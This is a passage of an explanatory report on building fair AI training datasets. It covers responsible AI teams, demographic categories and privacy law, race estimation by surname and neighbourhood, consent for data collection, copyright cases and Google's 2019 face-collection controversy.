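The claim that diverse teams build fairer datasets remains plausible but unproven. A proper test would give several teams the same brief, budget and deadline, vary who was on them, and compare the speakers each team recruited, the accuracy of its transcripts and the error rates of systems trained on its data. Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Malone-Gawu ran such a test. Comparing existing companies would be much less convincing, since a company that hires widely may also spend more on recruiting speakers.

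The survey gives one reason to doubt that hiring is enough. Twenty of the 47 respondents were Black, but only 11 of the 47 had experience of mitigating bias, so at least nine Black respondents had none. Cunningham and colleagues publish no breakdown by race. Black respondents may still have done more of this work than others, but a person's background does not determine what an employer asks them to do.

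The evidence of a burden is more direct, but also thin. Women and members of racial minorities told Malone-Gawu that they felt extra strain when colleagues expected them, openly or tacitly, to speak for inclusion in otherwise homogeneous teams. "You end up being the conscience in the room, and that gets heavy", said one. Both effects can occur together. For example, a Black engineer may catch a serious error in the transcripts but lose a week of the work that counts towards promotion.

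Howard University's project with Google avoided some of this by using a Black-owned transcription company, which paid people for their knowledge of the dialect. A company with a diverse team can apply the same principle by adding transcript checking to someone's job description, reducing that person's other duties and counting the work in appraisals.

Outside advisers can take on some of the responsibility for fairness if they come from the affected communities. One survey respondent proposed a community advisory board to bring Indigenous ideas of health into a project on clinical language. Google, Meta and Microsoft have set up external advisory boards, but according to Cunningham and colleagues these rarely include experts from the language communities that such technology has harmed most.

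### A responsible AI team that advises

Unlike volunteers, members of a dedicated team are paid to work on fairness, can learn the relevant statistics properly, and can compare problems across products. They can also repeat an unwelcome message without damaging their standing in the product team.

Teams and roles responsible for fairness have become more common. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Those from before about 2022 often described improvised work by individuals. Later ones describe designated engineers, designers, ethics specialists and policy analysts, and more regular procedures for testing fairness. At some companies, managers now judge staff partly by their documentation of how models perform.

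The review also describes a study in which Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as an important issue. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than surveying different people each time, although it still relies on what practitioners perceive.

Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers say that companies do not prioritise responsible AI work over other AI development. Practitioners describe severe understaffing, insecure posts and burnout. Senior staff direct new hires towards products, and start-ups have even less room for the work than large companies. In finance, human resources and healthcare, companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the experts to do it.

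These trends are compatible. If a company goes from two responsible AI specialists to six while its engineers increase from 200 to 1,000, each specialist covers about 167 engineers instead of 100.

The review relies mostly on what people told researchers. Besides the 106 papers that used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, with some overlap. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work and question them about it, and even fewer used controlled experiments. The complaint about priorities is consistent across many roles and years, but this doesn't show that three-quarters of companies neglect the work. People who agree to discuss responsible AI may be unusually frustrated by it. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for inclusion, so they knew the field well but also had a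 stake in it.

Even a well-staffed team may have little influence if it can only advise. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), another interview study, found that AI ethics staff measured and analysed problems while product teams decided what to do about them. The staff had to set speculative, hard-to-quantify harms against familiar figures for revenue and market share. One interviewee was frustrated by the compromises product teams made to move faster, but still thought product managers should have the final say.

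One argument for letting the product manager decide is that they have to answer for the cost, safety and usefulness of the whole product, whereas an adviser who is unaffected by delays may ask for too many. But the manager does not suffer the harm from a bad decision either. If the company releases the product with a 9.5% error rate for group B, most of the harm falls on the people in group B, who have no part in the decision.

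Advisers may also learn of a problem too late. Deng and colleagues found that many responsible AI tools examine a model's output and give little help with data collection or labelling. A team that relies on such tools would see the 9.5% only after someone had trained the model, by which time the recruiters would have moved on to other work.

### What happened to such teams in 2026

An advisory team also depends on executives wanting to keep it. Several people interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* lost their jobs, either before the study began or after their interviews. The study links such losses to recessions, when companies cut teams they regard as an unnecessary cost.

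Reorganisations continued in 2026. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people from its DeepMind laboratory to its global affairs organisation, which also handles lobbying and public policy. The move was due in early September as part of a wider reorganisation. Some people inside the company feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks in new models.

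Such a move could have advantages, since staff who deal with governments may take warnings about legal risk seriously. But it takes the team out of the laboratory that builds the models. That distance is a serious drawback for work on datasets, because the useful time to object is often during a planning meeting about who to record.

OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in the same summer. In July, Chen (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would take charge of both research and safety teams. In August, Dent (2026) wrote in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* that the company had reportedly disbanded a team that assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes. Putting research and safety under one person can bring safety into decisions earlier, but the person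 who hears a safety objection may then be the one who wants the release.

The changes to the OpenAI teams show how easily an executive can move or dissolve a specialist team, even at a company that has advertised the team's purpose. Those teams did not work on dataset fairness, so the changes do not show that companies were abandoning that work. But a responsible AI team that checks training data is unlikely to be better protected from such decisions than one that looks for catastrophic risks.

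### A team that can stop a release

Giving the team a veto addresses the main weakness of advice. If group B's error rate is above 8%, the product does not ship, so the manager has a strong reason to find the $14,100. Companies already let teams block releases over other kinds of fault, and one of Malone-Gawu's participants argued that auditing models "should be as routine as testing for security".

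There is very little evidence on how such vetoes work for fairness. One of Malone-Gawu's participants described the successful use of "ethics gates", or checkpoints, in a process of short development cycles. This is encouraging, but it is a single account, and a gate may be only a meeting where people discuss ethics before carrying on.

A veto can also fail because the test behind it is too small. Suppose the true error rate for group B is 9.5%, and the team tests the system on 1,000 words, about seven minutes of speech. If each word is an independent trial, the margin of error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the result would be compatible with anything from 7.7% to 11.3%. A product manager could reasonably argue that the system might meet the 8% limit. With 10,000 words, or just over an hour of speech, the range narrows to between 8.9% and 10.1%, entirely above the limit. In practice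 the team would need more than that, because errors cluster by speaker and an hour from one person is little evidence about a whole group. A team with the power to block therefore needs money for its own recordings.

People may also adapt to the test. If the limit applies to "group B" as a whole, a hurried team can recruit the members whose speech is closest to the mainstream. The error rate then falls below 8%, but the speakers with the strongest dialect features are no better off. The blocking team can make this harder by choosing its own test speakers and keeping their recordings from the people who build the training set.

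A veto may weaken everyone else's sense of responsibility. The product manager who trusted that colleagues had already approved a tool would have even more reason to do so if one of them could formally block it. The veto may also be weaker than it appears, since business units in lending can sometimes overrule fairness staff. A company that allows this should at least require a named executive to sign the decision and give reasons, so that a specific person is responsible for choosing to release the product at 9.5%.

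The best arrangement is probably to give the veto a narrow scope and leave most of the work with the builders. The limit for each group goes into the product requirements, the responsible AI team tests it, and one person in the collection team reports the hours recorded from each group every week. If the project lasts 20 weeks, group B needs about 10.7 hours a week. A team with only 120 hours after 18 weeks has averaged about 6.7 a week, so at that rate it would have had about 33 hours by the end of week five instead of 54. The manager could then still have hired another recruiter or raised the speakers' pay, and nobody would have needed to use the veto.

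## Choosing groups and getting permission to record them

A team can count the hours it records from group B each week only if someone has defined group B and knows which speakers belong to it. The company therefore has to choose the categories its dataset will use, then decide whether it may hold demographic data (records of people's race, gender, age, disability, language or similar attributes).

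### Who sets the categories

Testing the voice assistant by race alone can miss poor results for speakers of African American English, because not every Black customer speaks the dialect. Suppose half of the Black speakers in a test use it, and the assistant's error rate is 11% for them and 5% for the other half. A team that recorded only race would report an error rate of 8% for Black speakers. The product would meet the company's limit even though dialect speakers got much worse results.

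Clients, engineers, academic disciplines and laws all supply categories for grouping people, and it is often unclear who makes the final choice. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2020), Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations about demographic data. Of these, 34 came from for-profit technology companies, and about 80% worked in the United States. The researchers looked for people who tested systems for bias or knew the relevant policies, so the interviews provide little evidence about companies that did no such work. They also predate the European Union's AI Act.

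One product manager said that "almost nobody feels like they have the authority" to decide which groups matter most. A researcher said that after they found a product failed for a particular group, the policy team asked why anyone had tested for it when the company had no policy on the matter. A substantial minority of participants had shelved work on categories they considered important. Another product manager's team focused on gender because the company did not let it collect other demographic data.

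Clients can further narrow the choice of groups. A product manager in hiring software said customers in one foreign country did not consider demographics important, which made it hard to interest them in removing bias. In the United States, the industry relies on government employment forms. The product manager complained that the forms' categories dated from the 1960s, with six boxes for race and two for gender.

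Official categories change slowly. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the six groups that the US government adopted in 1997, which include no separate category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent. The government added one in 2024 and gave federal agencies until March 2029 to adopt it. A dataset that uses the older list can contain thousands of people from this group, but its labels can't be used to check how well a system serves them.

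Engineers also bring their own assumptions. Researchers use "positionality" for the way a person's background and experience shape their view of the world. *Products of Positionality* (Scheuerman and Brubaker, 2024) applies the idea to technology workers who shape identity concepts in computer vision. An engineer who has always been content to tick "male" or "female" may not notice that a form lacks other answers. Tests on the finished dataset won't expose the omission, because the missing group never appears in the results. Zhao and colleagues found that even dataset builders who recognised the influence of positionality struggled to identify its effect on a particular dataset.

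### Why coarse categories win

Broad categories produce larger groups, which are easier to recruit and test. Andrus and colleagues give the example of five attributes with four options each, which make 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A dataset of 1,000 speakers would average fewer than one speaker per combination. Including at least 200 speakers for each combination would require 204,800 people.

A manager in healthcare worried that endless subdivision would leave a patient with unusual answers in a group of one, when staff might have helped the patient better by placing them in a larger group. This is a fair objection, but Wang (2025) argues in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that the problem is serious only in the abstract, because the purpose of a test narrows the list of groups to consider. The voice assistant's builders have good reason to combine dialect with age, since older speakers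 may use different dialect features, but little reason to add religion. Some of the practitioners Andrus and colleagues interviewed used written complaints and other feedback to find groups that needed attention.

Wang also points out that a team can sensibly merge some small groups with other groups, but not all of them. A multiracial person may belong in another racial category or in a separate one, depending on the question. Non-binary people, by definition, do not belong with men or women.

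Medical datasets often merge sex and gender. Two of the dataset builders interviewed by Zhao and colleagues objected that recording gender as male or female erases many identities. But builders felt compelled to follow the norms of their field, even against their own beliefs. If the records contain only "male" and "female", nobody can pick out transgender or non-binary patients to check whether a model works badly for them.

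National statistics may lack figures for some groups. *The Social Construction of Visualizations* (2025) notes that the US census asks about sex in two categories and does not ask about gender. Someone building a dataset to match the US population therefore has no census figure for non-binary people.

Categories can also fail when a team uses them in another country. A builder told Zhao and colleagues that race does not work the same way in the South Asian country where they worked as it does in America. If a team applied the six US categories to speakers in India, almost everyone would fall under "Asian or Pacific Islander". The team would have no second group for comparison and would miss any gap in error rates linked to caste, religion, region or first language.

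A sensible compromise is to let people describe themselves in detail and then group their answers for each analysis, because the team cannot split coarse answers later. But detailed answers make people easier to identify. A speaker's age, dialect, disability and home town may together identify one person, which gives privacy staff a reason to object.

### Why legal and privacy staff refuse

Almost everyone Andrus and colleagues interviewed said that getting access to demographic data was a significant barrier. Companies that collected their own data nearly always knew users' gender and age, but few practitioners outside hiring, healthcare and some financial services could see data on race. A participant from a social media company said that people who saw the team's assessments always asked, "Where's race?"

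Privacy staff commonly apply the principle that a company should collect only the data it needs. This hinders fairness testing because a team cannot promise in advance that the testing will find anything. Estimating race from other information does not avoid the problem, because some privacy laws let people ask what a company holds about them, and it was unclear whether the company would have to disclose its guesses.

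Lawyers worry instead that test results could be used against the company in a lawsuit. Suppose the voice assistant team finds an error rate of 9.5% for Black customers and 4.6% for white customers, but the company releases the product anyway. The test report could then be evidence that the company knew about the gap. Without the test, customers would experience the same errors, but the company would have no such record. A lawyer whose job is to protect the company therefore has a good professional reason to refuse the data.

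Fear of bad publicity can also discourage companies from collecting demographic data. One product manager thought that customers who already distrusted the company's handling of data would react badly if it asked whether they were Black or white. But some participants said their companies had begun limited collection after public complaints about biased services.

Refusing permission to collect demographic data can become circular, because the team needs evidence of a disparity to justify collecting the data but needs the data to find the disparity. The team can't rely on the average error rate, which can hide the gap, as in the earlier budget example.

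One option is to run a small study with paid volunteers. Andrus and colleagues heard of companies that collected racial data for such studies with informed consent and strict legal review. The voice assistant team could recruit a few hundred test speakers this way without using its existing customers' records.

Clearer legal duties make permission easier to obtain. US mortgage lenders must collect demographic data, but the law nearly prohibits them from collecting it for other credit products. Hiring companies often use a rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of another's. For example, if an employer selects 50% of white applicants, a rate below 40% for Black applicants would call for investigation. The employer needs to know applicants' race to apply the rule.

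### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats attributes such as ethnicity and sexual orientation as "special categories" and by default forbids organisations from processing them. Gender and age are not on the list, which partly explains why companies are more willing to record them.

Valid consent can lift the ban, but people must give it freely. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument that job applicants cannot consent freely because employers have so much power over them. If that is right, consent is unreliable in hiring, where discrimination can deny someone a job.

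Article 10(5) of the AI Act makes an exception for providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment. They may process special-category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must protect people's rights with safeguards that include up-to-date security and privacy measures. Article 10(5) probably doesn't cover an ordinary voice assistant, so its builders would need another legal basis, such as consent.

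That was the position in early 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed extending the exception to AI systems outside the high-risk class and to organisations that use AI systems. The EU amended the Act later in 2026, so a legal team should check the exception's scope in the amended text. Even a broad exception only allows a company to process the data, which it still has to obtain.

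### Asking people and labelling them

A team can ask people about themselves, have others label them, or estimate their attributes statistically. Encryption can protect any of these records during a test, but it cannot correct errors in them.

| Method | Main source of error | Problem with consent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Few people answer, and they may be unusual | People may feel unable to refuse |
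| Labelling by others | Labellers rely on their own ideas of identity | The person often does not know |
| Surname and neighbourhood | Uncertain estimates blur gaps between groups | The person has not disclosed the attribute |
| Encrypted measurement | It keeps the errors in the original records | Secrecy does not amount to permission |

Self-report respects people's own account of their identity, but many do not answer. According to Osoba and colleagues, about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have given their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. A test on 10,000 of these members would include about 600 who had answered, and a group making up 5% of those respondents would have only 30 people. Respondents also differed systematically from other members. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically and got the direction of the bias right, but struggled to establish its size.

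Self-reported answers can also mislead an analyst. One platform described to Andrus and colleagues offered the gender options "male", "female", "custom gender" and "unknown". Someone who chose "custom gender" was not necessarily non-binary, and "unknown" included both people who had declined to answer and those who had left the information out. Some answers also go out of date. Wang notes that age changes predictably but gender does not, so a year of birth remains useful while an old gender record may be wrong.

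People may be more willing to share sensitive data when they know the purpose. A survey by He and colleagues asked 833 job seekers in Europe about schemes for sharing such data to test hiring systems. Respondents gave priority to privacy protection and the type of information requested when they ranked features directly, but the fairness goal and payment mattered more when they chose between complete schemes. They also trusted research centres more than companies. These were simulated choices, so fewer people might share their data in practice.

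Self-report is usually the best method for a new speech dataset, because the team is already talking to each speaker and can ask a few optional questions. Asking millions of existing customers through a pop-up would be much harder.

Builders who take photographs or text from the web often cannot ask the people concerned, so they pay data workers to label the material. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies. These workers brought their own ideas about identity to collection and labelling, and social biases entered the data when clients' instructions did not address those ideas. Hiring more labellers can reduce careless mistakes but won't remove assumptions they all share.

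Labels assigned by other people are the right measure when appearance matters. If a company wants to know whether its users treat people differently because of the race they appear to be, it needs to know how those people look to others. A consultant made this point to Andrus and colleagues, but also warned that guessing everyone's race could cause a public backlash. Zhao and colleagues recommend flexible schemes that can hold both self-reported labels and those assigned by others. This would stop a team from mistaking a stranger's guess for a person's own answer.

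### Estimating race from a surname and neighbourhood

A company that knows its customers' names and addresses can estimate their race. The standard US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It combines the racial breakdown of people with a given surname with the share of each racial group that lives in a given area:

probability of group = (surname share × area share) ÷ sum of these products for all groups

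Suppose census tables show that 50% of people with a customer's surname are Black, 45% are white and 5% belong to other groups. Of every 100,000 Black people in the country, four live in the customer's area. The figure is one for white people and two for others, and only the ratio of these rates, 4 to 1 to 2, affects the answer.

| Group | Surname share | Area ratio | Product | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
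| Black | 0.50 | 4 | 2.00 | 78% |
| White | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 18% |
| Other | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 | 4% |

The products add up to 2.55, and dividing each by this total gives the estimates.

The area ratio is easy to confuse with the racial makeup of the neighbourhood. If the country were 12% Black, 60% white and 28% other, the neighbourhood would be about 29% Black and 37% white. Living there still raises the estimate for this customer from 50% to 78%, because Black people are much more common there than in the whole country.

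If a company classified 1,000 such customers as Black, it would be wrong about roughly 216 of them. Osoba and colleagues instead count each person's test result towards every group's average, weighted by the estimated probability that the person belongs to that group. This customer's result would count 78% towards the average for Black customers and 18% towards the average for white customers.

This method avoids false certainty but can hide a real disparity. Suppose the true error rate is again 9.5% for Black customers and 4.6% for white customers. Half of the customers each have an 80% chance of being Black and a 20% chance of being white, and the other half have the reverse. If the estimates are accurate and errors depend only on race, the average error rate is 8.52% in the first half and 5.58% in the second. The weighted average for Black customers is then:

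0.8 × 8.52% + 0.2 × 5.58% = 7.9%

For white customers it is 6.2%. The measured gap is about 1.8 percentage points, compared with a true gap of 4.9, and the product appears to meet the 8% limit. Osoba and colleagues warn that measured disparities shrink towards zero when many people's estimates are spread across several groups.

BISG also assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. This is often false, for example where relatives with the same surname live near each other. Surnames taken through marriage can also cause errors. LinkedIn used tables from the 2010 census, which do not reflect later changes in the population.

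LinkedIn compared estimates with members' own answers and found that leaving out location slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups. Choosing the version with the best average fit would therefore make the estimates less reliable for the people most likely to be overlooked. The comparison covered only the 6% of members who had answered the survey, so the errors for everyone else may differ.

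The method does not transfer easily to the EU, which lacks a shared set of ethnic categories and comparable census tables. Migration status, religion and Roma descent matter to different degrees in different member states. Even in the United States, BISG estimates race, so a speech team cannot use it to determine whether someone uses African American English.

### Measuring without readable records

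Encryption can let an organisation compare groups without showing its staff any individual's race alongside that person's results. In a simple form described by He and colleagues, a trusted outside body splits each sensitive answer into two numbers by adding a random number to the answer's code and subtracting the same number from it. If the code is 3 and the random number is 41, one party stores 44 and the other stores −38. Neither number alone reveals the answer, but their average is 3. Software can use the two parts to calculate hiring rates for each group without revealing the original answer to either party.

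LinkedIn has deployed a more elaborate system. Its responsible AI team holds the race estimates, and a product team holds the results of the system under test. Both teams encrypt members' identifiers so that they can match records without seeing whose they are. The product team also encrypts its results so that the responsible AI team can weight and add them without reading them. The product team then decrypts only the totals needed to calculate the group averages, and LinkedIn deletes the individual records.

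Before a test, LinkedIn randomly changes about 5% of the self-reported answers, so nobody can be certain a record shows what a member said. More noise protects people better but makes small groups harder to measure. He and colleagues cite research in which noisy group statistics were reliable with 1,000 people at one privacy setting but needed more than 5,000 at a setting ten times as strict.

Osoba and colleagues tested two of LinkedIn's ranking systems and found no statistically significant racial disparity. This is good evidence that the encrypted process works at scale, but weaker evidence that the systems are fair. One test combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members, so the average could have hidden poor results for one of these groups. The reported margins of error also left out uncertainty in the race estimates.

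LinkedIn's rule for detecting bias was also lenient, because it detected bias only if the confidence intervals for different groups did not overlap. If two independent groups have error rates of 8.0% and 9.8%, each with a margin of error of one percentage point, their intervals overlap between 8.8% and 9.0%, but the difference is still statistically significant under a standard test.

Few small organisations could afford to copy the system. Osoba and colleagues report that testing software shared between two parties cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable single-party system. For a dataset with a few hundred paid speakers, keeping the speakers' own answers in a restricted file is probably a better use of the money.

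### Whether to hold the data at all

The main argument against collecting demographic data is that a company may use it for something other than fairness testing. Speech recordings labelled by ethnicity, for example, could help someone build a tool that guesses ethnicity from a person's voice. Osoba and colleagues also list re-identification and loss of trust among the risks, and say the harm falls hardest on the people the testing is meant to protect. Some practitioners told Andrus and colleagues that they were not confident their own companies would use the data only for fairness work.

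Organisations can also collect data instead of fixing the problem. Andrus and colleagues compare this with disputes over racial data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Critics argued that without a commitment to reduce health inequalities, the figures could encourage people to blame disadvantaged communities for their own illness. A fixed list of categories is also risky because later teams may treat it as a natural description of the population and stop looking for people it leaves out.

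The strongest reply is that a system's errors harm people whether or not anyone records which groups they belong to. In one healthcare organisation, a model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, for patients who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of information in Spanish. If they had deleted the language field to avoid discrimination, they could have missed the disparity and a practical way to reduce it.

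An independent body could hold the data, and a company could make an enforceable promise to use it only for fairness testing. These measures would reduce the risk of misuse, but someone would still have to choose the groups and act on the results. Andrus and colleagues warn that handing the data to an outside body may leave both problems unresolved. They also do not recommend simply making collection easier.

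The objections are stronger against estimating every customer's race than against asking paid test speakers who are free to refuse. The team can store the speakers' answers separately from their names and set a date for deleting the answers. Before it asks anyone, it should get the company to agree in writing on what will happen if a group's error rate exceeds 8%. Otherwise the company could ignore the result after the speakers have taken on the privacy risk.

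## Obtaining data and consent

Even with permission to hold demographic data, the voice assistant team still needs recordings of speech. It can copy them from the web (scraping), license an existing archive, or reuse what customers have said to the company's devices. It can also pay people to record themselves, or work with an organisation that represents the speakers. These options differ in price, speed and how much say the speakers have.

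### Five routes to data

| Route | Cost | Speed | Coverage | Legal risk | Usual consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraping | Almost nothing per item | Days or weeks | Vast, but skewed towards people who post a lot | Copyright and privacy claims, often years later | None |
| Licensing an archive | From cents per item to millions a year | Months of negotiation | Whoever is in the archive | Lower for copyright, uncertain for privacy | The owner agrees, but the people in the data may not know |
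| Reusing customer data | Low | Fast, once lawyers approve | Existing customers only | Privacy and consumer law, especially if the purpose changes | Notice or opt-out |
| Paid collection | High per item | Months or years | Whoever recruiters can reach | Low, if the consent forms are sound | Opt-in, with pay |
| Community partnership | High, much of it in staff time | Often the slowest | Deep for one group | Low, with limits on later use | Opt-in, plus a collective decision |

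Scraping yields the most material, but its coverage depends on who posts. A dataset builder told Zhao and colleagues that pictures from India, Japan and the United States were easy to find online, while those from African and Middle Eastern countries were not. Other builders tried to reduce legal risk by taking only images with a Creative Commons licence, which permits reuse, or by storing links instead of images. But the photographer normally grants the licence, and the person in the picture may not know about it.

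Licensing has a similar weakness, because the people who produced the data may not have agreed to its sale. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas give prices that range from €0.30 for an independent music track to the $60 million a year that Google pays Reddit, whose users had written many of their posts before anyone proposed the sale. Some deals share the money with the people who did the work. HarperCollins licenses books at $5,000 a title and splits the fee equally with authors, and union pressure won journalists at *Le Monde* a 25% share of revenue. A buyer also can't tell from a recording whether the speaker agreed to its use, so someone has to check the seller's paperwork.

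Some companies train models on customer data they already hold, which people supplied for another purpose. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of such reuse. Developers are training general-purpose models on brain recordings that clinics and researchers gathered under strict rules, in some cases decades ago. They often combine these recordings with commercial data from wearable devices. A patient who joined an epilepsy study in the 1990s could not have foreseen this use when giving consent.

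Customer data also has a coverage problem. If the voice assistant often misunderstands group B, those customers have less reason to keep using it, so the device logs will contain less of the speech the team most needs. Paid collection and community partnership are slower, but they let the team ask for the speech it lacks, such as conversations between older speakers of one dialect.

### Grades of consent

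Consent varies in strength, and the main difference lies in what happens to people who do nothing.

| Grade | What the organisation does | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | Takes the data without telling anyone | The data goes in |
| Notice | Announces the use, for example in its terms of service | The data goes in, and the person can avoid this only by giving up the service |
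| Opt-out | Announces the use and offers a way to refuse | The data goes in |
| Opt-in | Asks first and waits for a yes | The data stays out |
| Opt-in with pay and withdrawal | Asks first, pays, and removes the data on request | The data stays out, and anyone who said yes can change their mind |

Suppose the company writes to 100,000 customers about using their recordings. Only 10% read the message and act on it, and half of those are in favour. Under an opt-out rule, 5,000 people leave and 95,000 remain, whereas only 5,000 join under an opt-in rule. The opt-out dataset covers 19 times as many people, although the customers' opinions are the same in both cases. A 95% participation rate under an opt-out rule is therefore weak evidence of what customers want.

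Some consent schemes fall between grades. The large image dataset MONET offers removal on request, which is weaker than an opt-out with notice because only someone who already suspects a problem can use it.

A grade also describes the procedure and does not guarantee that anyone understood it. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, point to platforms whose users have supposedly agreed to AI training through long legal terms that few laypeople understand. Zhao and colleagues warn that poorly translated instructions can also lead to a breach of contract over consent. A speaker who signs a form in a second language may have agreed to less than the team thinks.

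When someone withdraws consent, a team can delete their recording and leave it out of the next release, but a model already trained on the recording will still be influenced by it unless the team retrains the model without it. The consent form should state which of these steps the company promises to take.

### What practitioners and the public want

In the same survey, published in November 2026, Loakman and Lin compared the views of 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public. They report that 64% of the practitioners and 90% of the public respondents opposed training on copyrighted material without explicit consent, while 31% and 4%, respectively, favoured allowing it.

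The question was whether companies should be able to train on "publicly available data", such as social media posts and YouTube videos, without explicit informed consent. It did not mention copyright. Most such material is under copyright, but respondents may have been thinking about privacy, so the result is better evidence of support for consent than of any view about copyright law.

The sample is also narrow. Loakman and Lin recruited in English through university email lists, industry contacts, social media, Reddit and a website where people exchange survey answers, and collected responses in 2025. Most respondents lived in Europe, and over half were born between 1981 and 1996. The researchers excluded academics and industry staff who rated their own knowledge of AI below three out of five. Even a random sample of 76 people would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The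 26-point gap between the two groups is still large enough to be real among people like these respondents.

Nobody told respondents what trade-offs requiring consent would involve. Someone who opposes unlicensed training might reconsider if the alternative were a worse product or a monthly fee. In the survey by He and colleagues, job seekers changed their priorities once they had to choose between complete schemes.

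### Why organisations scrape anyway

If about two-thirds of practitioners want explicit consent, their own views on consent cannot be the main reason so much training data is scraped. Those who object often don't set the budget. One builder told Zhao and colleagues that it was hard to convince anyone to spend "thousands and thousands" on a dataset of recordings. Another compared the urge to collect data cheaply, to the detriment of the people in it, to a colonial impulse.

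The demand for large datasets adds to the pressure. A participant in that study doubted that people would train on a fair dataset unless it was very large. Some builders responded by making small datasets for evaluation, where a few thousand carefully collected examples are useful. This lets them keep to their principles, but models are still trained on web data.

The problems with asking for permission also appear sooner than the problems with scraping. A team that asks gets refusals and unanswered emails, and its manager can see the delay. If the team scrapes instead, most of the people in the data never find out, and any complaint is likely to arrive years later, perhaps after the manager has moved to another job.

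Suppose that scraping saves $2 million and carries a 5% chance of a $20 million legal claim. The expected loss is $1 million, so scraping is cheaper on these figures. Paid collection would be cheaper only if the company estimated the chance of a claim at more than 10%. Like the earlier budget example, this calculation leaves out the people whose speech the company takes.

Past scraping makes further scraping easier, because researchers reuse existing datasets. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) examined 27 datasets of images of people that researchers had used to test for unfairness. Most were scraped, and only four mentioned consent from the people shown. Creators had withdrawn seven well-known datasets, but withdrawn datasets can still circulate as part of newer ones. A researcher who objects to scraping may therefore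 have to use a scraped test set or not test for unfairness at all.

### Where copyright litigation stands

Court cases could raise that 5% estimate. In the United States the dispute is mostly about fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission. In June 2025, two district judges sided with the developers on training with books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that each ruling depended on the evidence in that case. The *Bartz* judge treated Anthropic's library of pirated copies as a separate matter from training. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and Mills's *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (2026) dates the approval to July 2026.

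On September 29, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal search tool on material from its competitor Westlaw. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the case concerned 2,243 headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law.

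Lawyers disagree about how broadly the decision applies. Mills reads it as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Madigan (2026) gives generative AI companies a similar warning in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, though he writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. But according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case. The broad reading is premature until another court adopts it.

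A victory for copyright owners would make scraping riskier, but it would not give everyone in the data a say. A podcast's producer may own the recording while the guest whose dialect makes it valuable owns none of it. The voice assistant team could then settle the copyright question by buying a licence from the producer, without asking the guest.

### The Google face collection of 2019

Asking people directly does not ensure that they consent, as a project for Google's Pixel 4 phone showed. Google wanted the phone's face-unlock feature to work equally well on darker skin. Earlier face recognition systems had performed worse for Black people, partly because the training data contained too few of them. Google hired the recruitment firm Randstad to help collect more faces.

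Kahn (2019), in *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?*, summarises allegations that the *New York Daily News* reported in October 2019. Randstad's workers allegedly offered Black people a $5 gift card to fill in a survey and play a "selfie game", in which they followed a dot on a phone screen while the phone recorded their faces. Participants included students, homeless people and people attending the BET Awards. Many later said they had not known that the legal text they signed covered this use.

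Some workers also told the newspaper that they had instructions to approach homeless people, who would be unlikely to understand the agreement or talk to the media. Accounts differ on whether that order came from Google or Randstad. The evidence is what workers and participants told reporters, and no court tested it, but Google suspended the project and investigated whether Randstad had broken its rules on transparency and consent. The city government demanded an explanation from Google, as 11Alive reported in *Atlanta demands Google explain 'profoundly alarming' report accusing company of targeting homeless*.

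Google's contractor formally obtained opt-in consent, since participants signed a form and were paid. But it allegedly misled them, and people who think they are playing a game are less informed than a careful reader of a website's terms of service. IBM's Diversity in Faces project did not ask the people in its photographs for consent. Both companies were trying to make their data more diverse.

Google already had a consent policy, so a missing rule does not explain what happened. A likelier explanation is that the contractor had a target for darker-skinned faces, which are easy to count, and nobody measured how many participants understood the consent form. This is an inference, since the contract is not public. Google could have phoned 50 participants a week into the project and asked what they had agreed to. If many had described a game, it could have stopped after a few hundred recordings,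 before a newspaper found out.

### Sony's consent-based dataset

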